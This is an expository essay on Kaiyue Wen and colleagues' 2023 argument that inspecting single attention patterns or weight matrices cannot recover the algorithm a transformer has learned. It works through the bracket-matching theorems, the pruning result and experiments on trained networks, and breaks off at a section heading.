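# Kaiyue Wen on Why Inspecting Single Components Fails to Explain Transformers

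## Kaiyue Wen, the question, and the bracket-matching task

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and interpretability research tries to work out what algorithm such a network has learned. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that a popular approach, examining a single part of the network such as one weight matrix or one table of attention weights, does not reliably reveal the algorithm. They base their argument on a toy problem, matching brackets, which networks with very different internals solve about equally well.

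Kaiyue Wen was an undergraduate at Tsinghua University in Beijing when he made this argument with Yuchen Li, Bingbin Liu and Andrej Risteski of Carnegie Mellon University. They published it at NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest machine learning conferences. An earlier version, *(Un)interpretability of Transformers*, appeared at an ICML workshop the same year.

At Tsinghua, Wen belonged to the Yao Class, a selective computer science programme named after its founder, Andrew Yao. His homepage names six undergraduate advisers, among them Risteski, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Liu. He then went to Stanford for a PhD under Ma and Percy Liang. The homepage is somewhat out of date. In May 2026 it still listed him as a second-year student, and its latest news item was from September 2025. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), submitted in June 2026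 and revised on October 27, is a better guide to his current work. Ma and Liang are co-authors, so Wen is evidently still working with them.

He writes that his long-term goal is "to understand the physics behind deep learning", and he considers combining theory and experiment essential to it. The 2023 paper combines the two, with theorems about which networks can solve the task and experiments on which ones training produces. The bibliography site csauthors.net has 22 entries under *Kaiyue Wen* for 2022 to 2025 (at least two papers appear twice), on subjects that include cryptography, prompt tuning and the theory of optimization. His known views are technical. His blog post *From Weight Decay to Hyperball Optimization* is about the mathematics of training, and he has no known public statement on AI risk or governance.

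### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. For a language model these are words or pieces of words; in the bracket task they are single brackets. The network turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through several layers. Each layer first mixes information between tokens and then processes every token separately. With the vectors as the columns of a table $X$, Wen and colleagues write one layer as

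$$f(X) = g\Big(\mathrm{LN}\big(W_V X\;\sigma\big(C + (W_K X)^\top (W_Q X)\big)\big) + X\Big)$$

The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key yields a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. The mask $C$ sets that score to minus infinity if the second token comes later, so a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The softmax function $\sigma$ then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

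This table of weights is the attention pattern, which the layer uses to give each token a weighted average of the values. LayerNorm, the $\mathrm{LN}$ in the formula, subtracts the mean of the averaged vector's entries and rescales the vector to a standard length. The layer then adds the original vectors back. Finally, a feed-forward network $g$ processes each token separately. Most transformers run several attention heads in parallel in a layer, each with its own matrices and pattern. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a prediction of the next token.

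Attention patterns are tempting to interpret because they look like explanations. If the row for a verb puts most of its weight on the subject of the sentence, it is natural to conclude that the network has located the subject. Researchers have even extracted whole syntactic trees from attention maps.

### Skill neurons, a finding about single components

Wen had worked on individual components a year earlier. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for single neurons whose activity predicts the right answer to a task. Wen was second author and contributed equally with the first author, Xiaozhi Wang. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The neurons are in the transformer's feed-forward networks. Each network multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function,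 and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number the nonlinear function outputs is the activation of one neuron.

The method starts with prompt tuning, in which the researchers put a few extra vectors in front of the input and trained only those vectors to make the model perform the task, leaving its weights unchanged. For each neuron, they then averaged its activation on one of these vectors over the training data. An activation above that average predicts one label, and an activation below it predicts the other. The neuron's score is based on the accuracy of these predictions on separate data. A neuron that is nearly always wrong scores as well as one that is nearly always right, because reversing its predictions makes them accurate. The final score is the neuron's best score across the added vectors in each training run, averaged over five runs.

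On SST-2, a standard test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, the best single neuron in the language model RoBERTa-base reached 91.6% accuracy, and the whole prompt-tuned model reached 91.8%. Wang and colleagues report comparable results on all seven tasks they tried. That slightly overstates the results, because on one task the neurons reached 56.0% and the full model reached 70.0%.

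High accuracy alone would show only that the answer is present in the neuron, not that the model uses it. So Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the activations, starting with the highest-scoring neurons. The model's accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. They could also keep only the top skill neurons active, which cut the model to 66.6% of its parameters and made it about 1.4 times as fast.

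This is fairly compatible with the 2023 argument because the claims differ. A neuron can carry the verdict "positive" without giving any clue to how the network reached it. The noise experiment also goes beyond the neuron, since it measures the effect on the whole model's output. The 2023 paper has the more ambitious aim of recovering the procedure the network follows.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* targets what Wen, Li and two colleagues call "myopic" methods, which they define as methods "based on examining individual components only". In their conference slides, they specify that these components are attention patterns and single weight components. They explicitly leave room for work on circuits, where researchers trace a connected set of components across layers and study how they produce a behaviour together. The claim in the title is therefore limited to myopic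 methods.

### Why brackets

Judging whether an interpretation is right requires a task that people understand completely. People don't understand English that well, so Wen and colleagues chose Dyck languages, the sets of correctly nested strings of brackets. With round and square brackets, "[()]" is a valid string and "([)]" is not, because its round bracket closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. In "[()]", the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 0. A Dyck language is bounded if the depth has a maximum, and $\mathrm{Dyck}_{k,D}$ denotes the language with $k$ types of bracket and a maximum depth of $D$.

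These strings are closer to real language than they look. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language, the standard formal model of nested syntax, can be derived from a Dyck language by simple operations, as Yao, Peng and colleagues explain in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021). The limit on depth is also fairly realistic, since natural sentences rarely embed clauses in the middle of one another more than three deep.

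The network's task is to predict the next bracket from the ones before it. In one example from the slides, the prefix "( [ ] (" is followed by ")". A network might assign a probability of 40% to ")", 30% to "[", 20% to "(", 5% to "]" and the rest to the symbols for the start and end of a string. Training adjusts the weights to bring such predictions closer to the actual next brackets.

Several continuations are usually legal, so even a perfect network cannot always predict the next bracket correctly. In the theoretical part of the paper, the next bracket is open with a fixed probability $q$, shared equally among the types, and otherwise closed. The exceptions are that it must be open at depth zero and closed at maximum depth. Suppose $q$ is one half, there are two types of bracket, and the maximum depth is at least three. After "( [ ] (", the ideal prediction is 25% for each open bracket,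 50% for ")" and zero for "]".

Getting those numbers right requires only the current depth and the type of the last unmatched open bracket. A parser can get both from a stack, a list that allows adding or removing items only at the top. It adds each open bracket to the stack and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes. For "( [ ] (" it adds "(", adds "[", removes "[" and adds "(". Two items are left, so the depth is two, and the top one is a round bracket, so the only closing bracket that can come next is ")".

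A transformer has no stack, but attention offers an obvious substitute. If each token put its attention weight on the last unmatched open bracket, the network would have access to the top of the stack. This attention pattern is called stack-like, and two earlier papers had given good reason to expect it.

### The case for stack-like attention

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found it in trained networks. They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on 32,000 strings of up to 50 brackets, then tested them on longer strings. The networks had to predict every legal next bracket at every position, and a single error made the whole string count as wrong. Only one of the two versions received an extra starting symbol before each string.

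With two types of bracket, the version with the starting symbol got 93.34% of strings right at lengths 76 to 100 and 58.82% at lengths 102 to 126, while the version without it got 14.52% and practically zero. In the second layer of the version with the symbol, nearly all of a token's attention went to either the last unmatched open bracket or the starting symbol, which represented an empty stack.

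To measure the resemblance, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether, for each closing bracket, at least one head gave its highest weight to the bracket that would be on top of the stack. They left out closing brackets after which nothing remained open. The networks with the starting symbol always passed this test at the lengths they had trained on and mostly passed it on longer strings. Across lengths from 50 to 100, the share of strings that passed had a correlation of about 0.9 or more with accuracy.

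The test is lenient because one head out of four is enough and only the position of the largest weight counts, so a head could spread most of its attention elsewhere and still pass. Even so, on two types of bracket, the networks without the starting symbol almost never passed, even at lengths of 40 to 50, where their accuracy was close to perfect. Some networks in 2020 therefore already solved the task at familiar lengths without stack-like attention. Since these networks collapsed on longer strings, one could reasonably take the stack-like pattern as a sign that a network had learned the real rule. Wen and colleagues later cast doubt on that link.

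Yao and colleagues contributed a proof. Earlier theoretical work had shown that transformers face limits on Dyck languages of unbounded depth. Yao and colleagues showed that with bounded depth, two layers are enough for any number of bracket types and any maximum depth. Their construction works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each token attends to all the tokens before it and computes its depth. One can see why this is possible by counting each open bracket as +1 and each closed one as −1: the average is then the depth divided by the number of brackets so far.
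2. In the second layer, the token uses its depth to find the last unmatched open bracket. After "( [ ]", for instance, the depth is one, and the most recent open bracket at depth one is the "(" at the start.

The construction needs token vectors whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of bracket types, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. It also needs a suitable position signal, for which Yao and colleagues use the token's place in the string divided by the string's length. In their experiments, trained networks with this signal stayed nearly perfect on strings much longer than those in training.

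Together, the two papers offer a proof that a transformer can imitate a stack and experimental evidence of one doing so. But there may be many other solutions, and the proof doesn't determine which one training will find. By 2023 other researchers had built transformers by hand that worked in very different ways and did equally well on the training data.

Wen and colleagues therefore asked whether trained networks resemble these theoretical constructions, and whether stack-like attention is the norm or the exception in practice. They also wanted a principled account of what prevents recovering a transformer's algorithm from individual attention patterns, since a few misleading examples could be bad luck. Their last and most practical question was whether some measurable property predicts how well a network will handle longer strings, even if nobody can fully reconstruct what it is doing.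 Many networks perform almost perfectly on the kind of data they trained on but differ widely on longer strings.

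## What the proofs show about attention patterns and weight matrices

Wen and colleagues prove three theorems. Theorems 1 and 2 are about attention patterns in two-layer transformers that solve the bracket task. Theorem 3 is about single weight matrices and applies to transformers of any depth, whatever their task.

### The balance condition

Two layers are enough for bounded Dyck languages, so Wen and colleagues study two-layer networks. To simplify further, they assume a minimal first layer, whose output for a bracket depends only on its type and depth. In "( [ ] [ ]", for example, both "[" brackets have depth two, so the first layer outputs the same vector for both and the second layer has no information about which came first.

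Write $\tau_{t,d}$ for token number $t$ at depth $d$, and $e(\tau_{t,d})$ for the first layer's output for it. The numbering goes in pairs: token $2i-1$ opens bracket type $i$, and token $2i$ closes it. A network is balanced if

$$\big(e(\tau_{2i-1,d'}) - e(\tau_{2i,d'-1})\big)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,\big(e(\tau_{2j_1,d_1}) - e(\tau_{2j_2,d_2})\big) = 0$$

for all types $i, j_1, j_2$ and all depths $d', d_1, d_2$ from one up to the maximum. The first factor is the difference between an open bracket and its partner, the bracket that closes it, whose depth is one lower. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the second layer's key and query matrices. Placed between the vectors of an earlier bracket and the last bracket, they give the attention score between the two. The final factor is the difference between two closing brackets, either of which could be the last token so far.

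Multiplying this out shows that the gap between the scores of an open bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket comes last. Suppose "[" scores 3 and "]" scores 1 when ")" comes last. When another closing bracket comes last, the scores may be 5 and 3, or −1 and −3, but not 5 and 1.

Softmax turns a fixed gap in scores into a fixed ratio of weights. For example, a gap of 2 makes the weight on "[" about 7.4 times the weight on "]". Because this ratio is fixed and each bracket has the same value vector whatever the last token is, the two contributions always cancel if the value of "]" is −7.4 times the value of "[". They should cancel because a matched pair doesn't affect which bracket can come next.

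According to Theorem 1, a network with a minimal first layer must be balanced to predict optimally on strings of every length, provided that no bracket's value vector becomes zero when LayerNorm centres it. If the network is balanced, some value matrix and feed-forward network will make it optimal, but badly chosen values can still make it fail.

### Why an unbalanced network fails on long strings

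The proof that balance is necessary starts from a prefix that ends in a closing bracket, with at least one bracket still open. It then inserts more and more copies of one matched pair earlier in the string. The insertions change neither the final depth nor the last unmatched open bracket, so the correct prediction stays the same, though the attention output may change.

Call the last bracket $b$. Each earlier bracket $a$ contributes

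$$u_b(a) = \mathcal{P}_\perp \exp\!\big(e(a)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, e(b)\big)\, W_V\, e(a)$$

to the attention output, where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $\mathcal{P}_\perp$ subtracts the mean of the entries. Softmax would also divide by the sum of the exponentials, but LayerNorm rescales the result anyway. (The paper writes $u$ with two arguments and switches their order between Equations 12 and 13. Putting the last bracket in the subscript avoids the confusion.)

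Let $v$ be the total contribution of the original prefix. Let $r$ be the residue of one inserted pair, meaning the sum of the contributions of its two brackets. After $\beta$ insertions, LayerNorm's output is

$$\frac{v + \beta r}{\lVert v + \beta r \rVert}$$

As a made-up example that ignores the centring, suppose $v$ is (1, 0) if the last unmatched bracket is round and (0, 1) if it is square, and each inserted pair leaves a residue $r$ of (0.1, 0.1). With no insertions, the outputs for the two prefixes are far apart. After 100 insertions they are about (0.74, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.74), and after 1,000 about (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711). In the limit both equal $r/\lVert r \rVert$, which does not depend on the original prefix. Because the feed-forward network is continuous, its predictions for the two prefixes also converge, even though the correct closing bracket is ")" for one and "]"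 for the other. A network that is optimal at every length therefore cannot leave any residue.

If $r$ is zero, the contributions of the open bracket and its partner have opposite directions and equal lengths. Equating the lengths and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{score}_b(\text{open}) - \text{score}_b(\text{partner}) = \ln \frac{\lVert \mathcal{P}_\perp W_V\, e(\text{partner}) \rVert}{\lVert \mathcal{P}_\perp W_V\, e(\text{open}) \rVert}$$

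The right-hand side does not involve $b$, so the gap in scores is the same for every last bracket, which is the balance condition.

Wen and colleagues liken the argument to the pumping lemma, a standard tool for proving that no finite-state machine can recognise a given language. By the lemma, if such a machine accepts a long enough string, some segment of that string can be repeated any number of times and the machine will still accept the result. Both arguments use repetition to expose a limited memory. The machine has finitely many states, and the transformer has a fixed-length vector that the residue gradually fills.

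The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, whereas the experiments use cross-entropy, the usual choice for language models. Cross-entropy has no exact optimum on this task, because some brackets are illegal and a softmax can give them zero probability only with infinite parameters. I'd be surprised if this difference mattered much, because the proof mainly requires the optimal predictions for the two prefixes to differ. Wen and colleagues think a similar analysis could plausibly work for cross-entropy if the training targets gave every token a small probability.

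The minimal first layer is a more serious restriction. Wen and colleagues argue that it does not weaken their conclusions, because relaxing it can only add solutions. This is right about the variety of solutions, but the balance requirement does not carry over as easily. In the construction by Yao and colleagues, the second layer uses positions as well as depth to select the one open bracket it needs. Matched pairs then get no attention weight, so they do not have to cancel.

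### Solving the task with uniform attention

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition trivially. If $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are zero, every score is zero and so is the left-hand side of the equation. The sufficiency proof then gives each combination of type and depth its own direction. An open bracket's value is a unit vector in that direction, its partner's value is the negative of that vector, and the starting token's value is zero. For "( [ ] [ ]", with $x$ as the vector for "(" at depth one and $y$ as the vector for "[" at depth two, the values are:

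| Token | start | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Value | 0 | $x$ | $y$ | $-y$ | $y$ | $-y$ |

Each of the six tokens has a weight of one sixth, so the attention output is $x/6$, which LayerNorm scales back to $x$. The layer then adds the last bracket's vector, which supplies the current depth of one. The feed-forward network can use both to identify the open bracket at depth one as round, so it allows only ")" as the closing bracket.

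When several brackets are open, several vectors remain. After "( [", the output points halfway between the directions for "(" at depth one and "[" at depth two. The current depth is two, so the feed-forward network selects the square bracket. The proof uses a six-layer feed-forward network for this, whereas the feed-forward networks in ordinary transformers have two layers.

A stack-like pattern leads to the same answer on "( [ ] [ ]". It puts nearly all the weight on "(", so the attention output is close to $x$ even before LayerNorm. On other strings, a network with a minimal first layer cannot produce an exact stack-like pattern. In "( ) ( [ ]", both "(" brackets have the same type and depth, so they must get the same weight, although the first is already closed.

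In Corollary 1, Wen and colleagues make the first layer's attention uniform too. That layer averages +1s and −1s as in the construction by Yao and colleagues, with the starting token as a constant for comparison. After "( [ ]", the brackets average 1/4 and the starting token also contributes 1/4, so their ratio gives the depth, one. The strings "(" and "( (" have different depths but would produce identical averages without the starting token. Including it lets a two-layer transformer with uniform attention and no position signal generate strings of any length, as long as the maximum depth is fixed.

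The attention pattern of such a network depends only on the length of the string, so it contains no information about the brackets. The algorithm is simple. It keeps a tally of open minus closing brackets for each type and depth, but it is visible only in the values and the feed-forward network. Someone who looked only at the value vectors might guess it, because matching brackets have opposite values. Theorem 1 is therefore an argument against relying on attention patterns, but it doesn't show that inspecting other single components fails.

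Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) provide independent support for the corollary in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They study C-RASP, a programming language whose programs convert directly into transformers, and prove that it can express bounded Dyck languages with any number of bracket types. C-RASP can move information between positions only by counting how many tokens so far have some property, which requires only uniform attention.

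They also prove that uniform attention is inefficient for a family of lookup tasks, where the network must retrieve the item that matches a query. A uniform-attention transformer needs a width that grows exponentially with a size parameter $m$, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width that grows only in proportion to $m$. A reasonably small network that solves a large task of this kind must therefore have non-uniform attention somewhere, so the freedom in attention patterns that Corollary 1 establishes for brackets does not extend to every task.

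### The role of LayerNorm and the case for larger models

The claim about strings of any length also depends on how LayerNorm works. LayerNorm divides a centred vector by its length or by a constant $C_{LN}$, whichever is larger, and Theorem 1 sets the constant to zero. After 999 brackets with only one still open, the surviving vector has a length of 1/1,000. With a constant of zero, LayerNorm scales the vector back to full length. With a constant of 0.01, the vector would reach only a tenth of full length, and on longer strings it would shrink toward zero. Standard software uses a small positive constant, so perfect prediction at every length is an idealization. Yao and colleagues used similar amplification in a construction for brackets of unlimited depth. Their LayerNorm can magnify small differences by a factor that grows with the length of the string, which allowed them to avoid an earlier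 impossibility result.

The sufficiency proof also depends on where the layer applies LayerNorm. In the paper's version, LayerNorm acts on the attention output before the layer adds the token's own vector. In the standard GPT layer, the addition comes first. The token's vector then keeps its size while the attention output shrinks with length, and LayerNorm cannot enlarge one without the other. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the sufficiency proof fails for the standard layer, though similar balance conditions are still necessary. Apart from a special case, a balanced network with this layer cannot be perfect at every length. On strings up to some fixed length, however, the attention output is small but not zero, so the feed-forward network could in principle still use it.

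Their argument extends to larger models because a wider network can contain the same construction, and a deeper one can use its extra layers to pass vectors on unchanged. Adding capacity therefore never removes the solutions with uninformative attention. This is convincing about what is possible on brackets, but it does not show how common such solutions are in large models trained on language. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction for a broader class of grammars, but it does not help answer that question because it hard-codes attention by position and does not consider balance.

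### Networks that are only nearly optimal

Real training never reaches an exact optimum, so Theorem 2 covers networks that are nearly optimal on strings of length $N$. It limits the residue of each matched pair:

$$\lVert r \rVert \le \frac{C}{N}\,P$$

$P$ is the size of the attention output, before LayerNorm, for a short prefix whose only matched pair is at the very end. $C$ depends on the maximum depth, on how close the loss is to its optimum, and on how sharply the feed-forward network responds to small changes in its input. The limit on each pair's residue halves when the string's length doubles. Since a string of length $N$ has room for about $N/2$ matched pairs, their combined residue is at most about $CP/2$, however long the string is.

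The proof again compares two long prefixes that differ in their last unmatched open bracket. Their correct predictions are clearly different, so the network's outputs must be too. This would be impossible if the matched pairs dominated the attention output. Corollary 2 extends the result to networks that minimize the loss plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights, if the penalty is weak enough.

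The theorem requires an extremely low loss, below $\epsilon(q(1-q)/k^2)^N$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number, $q$ is the probability of an open bracket and $k$ is the number of bracket types. With two types and $q$ at one half, the bound is $16^{-N}\epsilon$. The theorem also requires $N$ to be more than eight times the maximum depth, so for a maximum depth of four, $N$ is at least 33, and $16^{-33}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. "Loss" here must mean the excess over the best possible loss, since the next bracket is random and even perfect predictions have a sizeable squared error.

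The bound is so extreme because the two prefixes in the proof may be very rare, so a network could get them wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. Ordinary training does not come close to meeting the bound. The paper's main experiments also fall outside the theorem, because they use a maximum depth of four and training strings of fewer than 28 brackets. Theorem 2 makes it plausible that good networks are roughly balanced, but whether trained networks are balanced has to be measured.

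### How two different networks can share a weight matrix

Theorem 3 applies to any transformer with $L$ layers and weights of limited size, not just those that process brackets. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one can prune a wider transformer with $4L$ layers and random weights between −1 and 1 into a close imitation of the original. Pruning means setting some of the weights to zero and leaving the others as they are.

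The argument comes from work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large random networks contain smaller ones that happen to be good. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) supplied the key step in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*. Suppose the target weight is 0.3 and the available random weights are 0.83, −0.41, 0.56 and −0.12. None of them is close to 0.3, but 0.83, −0.41 and −0.12 add up to exactly 0.3. Since $n$ weights have $2^n$ subsets, a few more random weights greatly improve the precision. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes a number of weights proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with about $1/\epsilon$ if a single weight had to be close enough.

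Wen and colleagues extend this from single weights to whole layers. The query and key matrices affect attention scores only through their product, so they prune two random matrices until the product is close to the one they want. Two layers of the random network approximate each layer of the original, which uses $2L$ layers, and the other $2L$ pass their input on.

Corollary 3 follows because these idle layers can be anywhere in the network. Suppose we pick any one weight matrix in the random network and any two smaller transformers that do different things. We can prune the random network to imitate either transformer, making the layer that contains the matrix idle in both cases. The pruned matrix is then identical in the two pruned networks, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting it alone.

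One objection is that the shared matrix is in a layer that has no real effect on the model's output. If it is a value matrix, for instance, the proof sets it to zero. A researcher would rather inspect matrices that affect the model's behaviour. But identifying them requires a test on the whole network, such as adding noise to a component and measuring the change in the output, which already goes beyond a myopic method. The corollary also covers only one matrix at a time, so a few matrices together might still reveal the difference.

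Theorem 1 sets the LayerNorm constant to zero, whereas the proof of Theorem 3 needs it to be positive and adds a way to switch LayerNorm off. The two theorems therefore describe slightly different networks, but this does little harm because neither relies on the other. Later work makes the pruning result look fairly robust. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved that pruned random attention can imitate any attention mechanism, and they extended this to transformers without normalization layers. In their experiments, the error fell exponentially as the random network's hidden dimension grew. They present this as the first such proof for transformers, although Theorem 3 is two years older.

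Theorem 3 shows that suitable prunings exist, but Pensia and colleagues point out that finding them is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Ordinary training gradually adjusts all the weights rather than searching for prunings, and the theorem doesn't imply that training would produce two different networks that share a matrix.

The constructions for brackets have the same limitation, and Wen and colleagues say that their theory is about whether solutions exist. Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, partly because training may never find a solution that a theorist builds by hand. Their small transformers learned bounded Dyck languages with two types of bracket at every length they were trained on. But when trained only on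 short strings, they did not generalize reliably to much longer ones, although solutions that work at every length exist.

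## What trained models show, in the paper and in later work

The proofs show that networks with uninformative attention can solve the bracket task, but not that ordinary training produces them. To test whether it does, Wen and colleagues trained many small networks and compared their attention patterns.

The main networks had two layers, one attention head and vectors of 50 numbers. They trained on complete strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. In the test, a network was given the part of a string before a closing bracket and had to predict which type of bracket came next. Every network was at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training.

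The 97% accuracy is a little less impressive than it sounds. In long random strings of this kind, about five in eight closing brackets come directly after the bracket they close, so the last token is enough to predict them. A network that used only this clue and otherwise guessed between the two types would score about 81%. A network that scores 97% must be using more than this clue, but it could still be wrong on up to 8% of the harder cases.

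Most of the attention patterns were not stack-like. They changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate, and whether the network received a position signal, although networks without one also reached 97% accuracy. Wen and colleagues then fixed attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, which reached over 99% accuracy. This is their most direct evidence that attention patterns can be uninformative in practice, at least at familiar lengths. It also shows that training can find a solution like the one in Corollary 1 when the attention is fixed in advance.

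The evidence that stack-like attention is the exception is less precise. The paper shows heatmaps of example networks but gives no count of how many networks passed a test like the one Ebrahimi and colleagues used.

### How much the patterns differ

Wen and colleagues did put a number on how much the patterns differ from one another. Their measure, attention variation, is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights in two patterns. If one network's row is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another's is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), that row adds 0.98. They used the string "]](((())))", which contains both types of bracket at every depth, and averaged over 40 random initializations of each kind of network:

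| Patterns compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard networks with a position signal | 2.20 |
| Standard networks without a position signal | 2.27 |
| Networks with a minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Purely random patterns | 2.85 |

They conclude from the first two rows that different initializations lead to very different attention. However, patterns can differ by more than the random baseline, because random patterns spread their weight over many tokens and so stay fairly close to one another. Two patterns that each put all their weight on a single token, but never the same one, would differ by 2 in almost every row, or about 30 in total for this string.

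In additional experiments with two- and three-layer networks on other strings, variation in some layers far exceeded the random baseline of 3.33. It was below 0.25 in the first layer, between 5 and 9.5 in the second, and around 24 to 26 in the third. The third layers must therefore have focused sharply on different tokens. The first layers of the three-layer networks agreed because their attention was close to uniform, which a network also needs to compute depth by averaging.

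The fall to 0.24 is harder to reconcile with the paper's claims. According to the abstract, training reaches "vastly different solutions" even when the architecture is severely constrained. Yet in the most constrained networks, 40 different starting points led to nearly the same pattern. Wen and colleagues suggest that the constraints limit the variation. Large differences reappeared when they changed the learning rate or the way the first layer encodes type and depth, so the claim holds for these networks when design choices vary, but not when only the random seed does. Theorem 1, which describes these same networks, permits a huge range of attention patterns, but training seems to reach only a small part of that range for any one design.

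Variation measures how much attention patterns differ between networks, not how hard they are to understand. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Dyck prefixes, strings that may stop while some brackets are still open. Variation among standard networks rose to 11.92 with a position signal and 14.51 without one, while it stayed at 0.34 among networks with a minimal first layer. They attribute the 14.51 to a split between networks that attend mostly to the current position and networks that attend mostly to the start of the string. Both patterns are easy to describe, although neither picks out the bracket that has to close next. Conversely, 40 networks could show low variation because they share a pattern that nobody understands.

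### A similar network with stack-like attention

Stack-like attention does appear under other conditions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) also trained networks with two layers and one head on bounded Dyck languages. The first layer spread its attention broadly to compute depth, and the second attended to the most recent unmatched open bracket, much as in the construction by Yao and colleagues. They cite the 2023 paper by Wen and colleagues and borrow its notation, but do not discuss why their results differ.

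The size of the task may be the reason. The uniform-attention construction gives every combination of bracket type and depth its own direction. Wen and colleagues' task has eight such combinations, which fit easily into 50 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues used 20 types and a maximum depth of 10, which makes 200 combinations, but their vectors had only 32 dimensions. In that case, looking up the one relevant bracket is probably much easier than tallying all of them. This would fit the proof by Altabaa and colleagues that uniform attention is inefficient for lookup tasks. If this explanation is right, stack-like attention should become more common as the number of bracket types grows, which would be easy to test.

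Even these readable patterns were an imperfect guide to behaviour. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention by putting all the weight on the highest-scoring token. The simplified network closely matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right. The original sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest score but still put too much weight on others. Summarizing the head as "finds the last unmatched open bracket" would therefore have overestimated the network.

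Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, understating how well the network generalizes. Friedman and colleagues compressed the second layer's keys and queries to as few as four dimensions, and the network still made nearly all the same predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the compressed version often disagreed with it. A description that fits the training data can therefore make a network look better or worse than it is.

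### Training networks to be balanced

Wen and colleagues also looked for a property that predicts accuracy on longer strings. They tested networks with a minimal first layer on prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length, where ordinary training gave results "far from optimal". For each network they computed the balance violation, which is the size of the residue a matched pair leaves in the attention output divided by the size of the output for a short prefix. Networks with larger violations tended to be less accurate on the long strings, as the theory suggests.

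They then added a contrastive penalty to the training loss:

$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r,\,p_r}\Big[\lVert \mathcal{T}(s \mid p_r \oplus s) - \mathcal{T}(s) \rVert_F^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a training string, $p_r$ is a block of $r$ nested pairs of brackets, and $p_r \oplus s$ is $s$ with that block in front. $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the network's raw predictions for $s$, with or without the block. For example, the network processes "( [ ]" and "[ ] ( [ ]", and the penalty grows with the difference between its two sets of predictions for "( [ ]". Since the added block is already complete, it should not change the predictions. The penalty reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on the long strings.

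This makes the theory useful, but it is only weak evidence that balanced attention causes the improvement. The penalty acts on the network's final predictions, so any change that makes the network ignore completed brackets can lower it, including changes in the feed-forward networks. Attention could become more balanced as a side effect.

The results for Dyck prefixes support this doubt. The penalty again reduced the violation and significantly improved accuracy, but the violation no longer predicted which networks would do well on long strings. This matters because the theorems are about prefixes, and complete strings are a special case. Perfect balance may be necessary for perfect prediction at every length, but the degree of imbalance does not reliably predict which imperfect networks will perform better.

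### Readable patterns that play no part in the task

The copying experiment shows the reverse problem, in which attention patterns are easy to interpret but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained networks to output exactly the string of brackets they received. A four-layer network did this with over 96% accuracy. Its second layer seemed to attend to particular brackets, its third to closing brackets, and its fourth to everything except one type of bracket. None of these patterns has anything to do with copying. Each layer adds a token's own vector back after attention, so the token can reach the output without attention.

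A one-layer network with over 90% accuracy also seemed to attend only to closing brackets. But in another four-layer network, some readable patterns were not misleading. They focused on the current position, which is a good way to copy.

Copying is an extreme case because each token already contains its own answer. Predicting a closing bracket often requires information from earlier tokens, which a network can get only through attention. The experiment is therefore best taken as a reason to check that a network uses a pattern before trusting it.

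The obvious check is to disable the head and see what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers moved from looking at attention patterns to this kind of test, partly because very different patterns can produce identical predictions. But if two heads do the same job, disabling either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant.

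Wen and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies that seem to disagree about whether important heads can be interpreted. One disabled individual heads and found that the most important ones usually could not be interpreted. The other removed heads gradually while the rest of the network adapted, and most of the remaining heads had a recognizable function. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the result depends on whether the other heads can adjust, and they suggest thinking of a group of heads as jointly doing one job.

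### Following brackets through a sparse network

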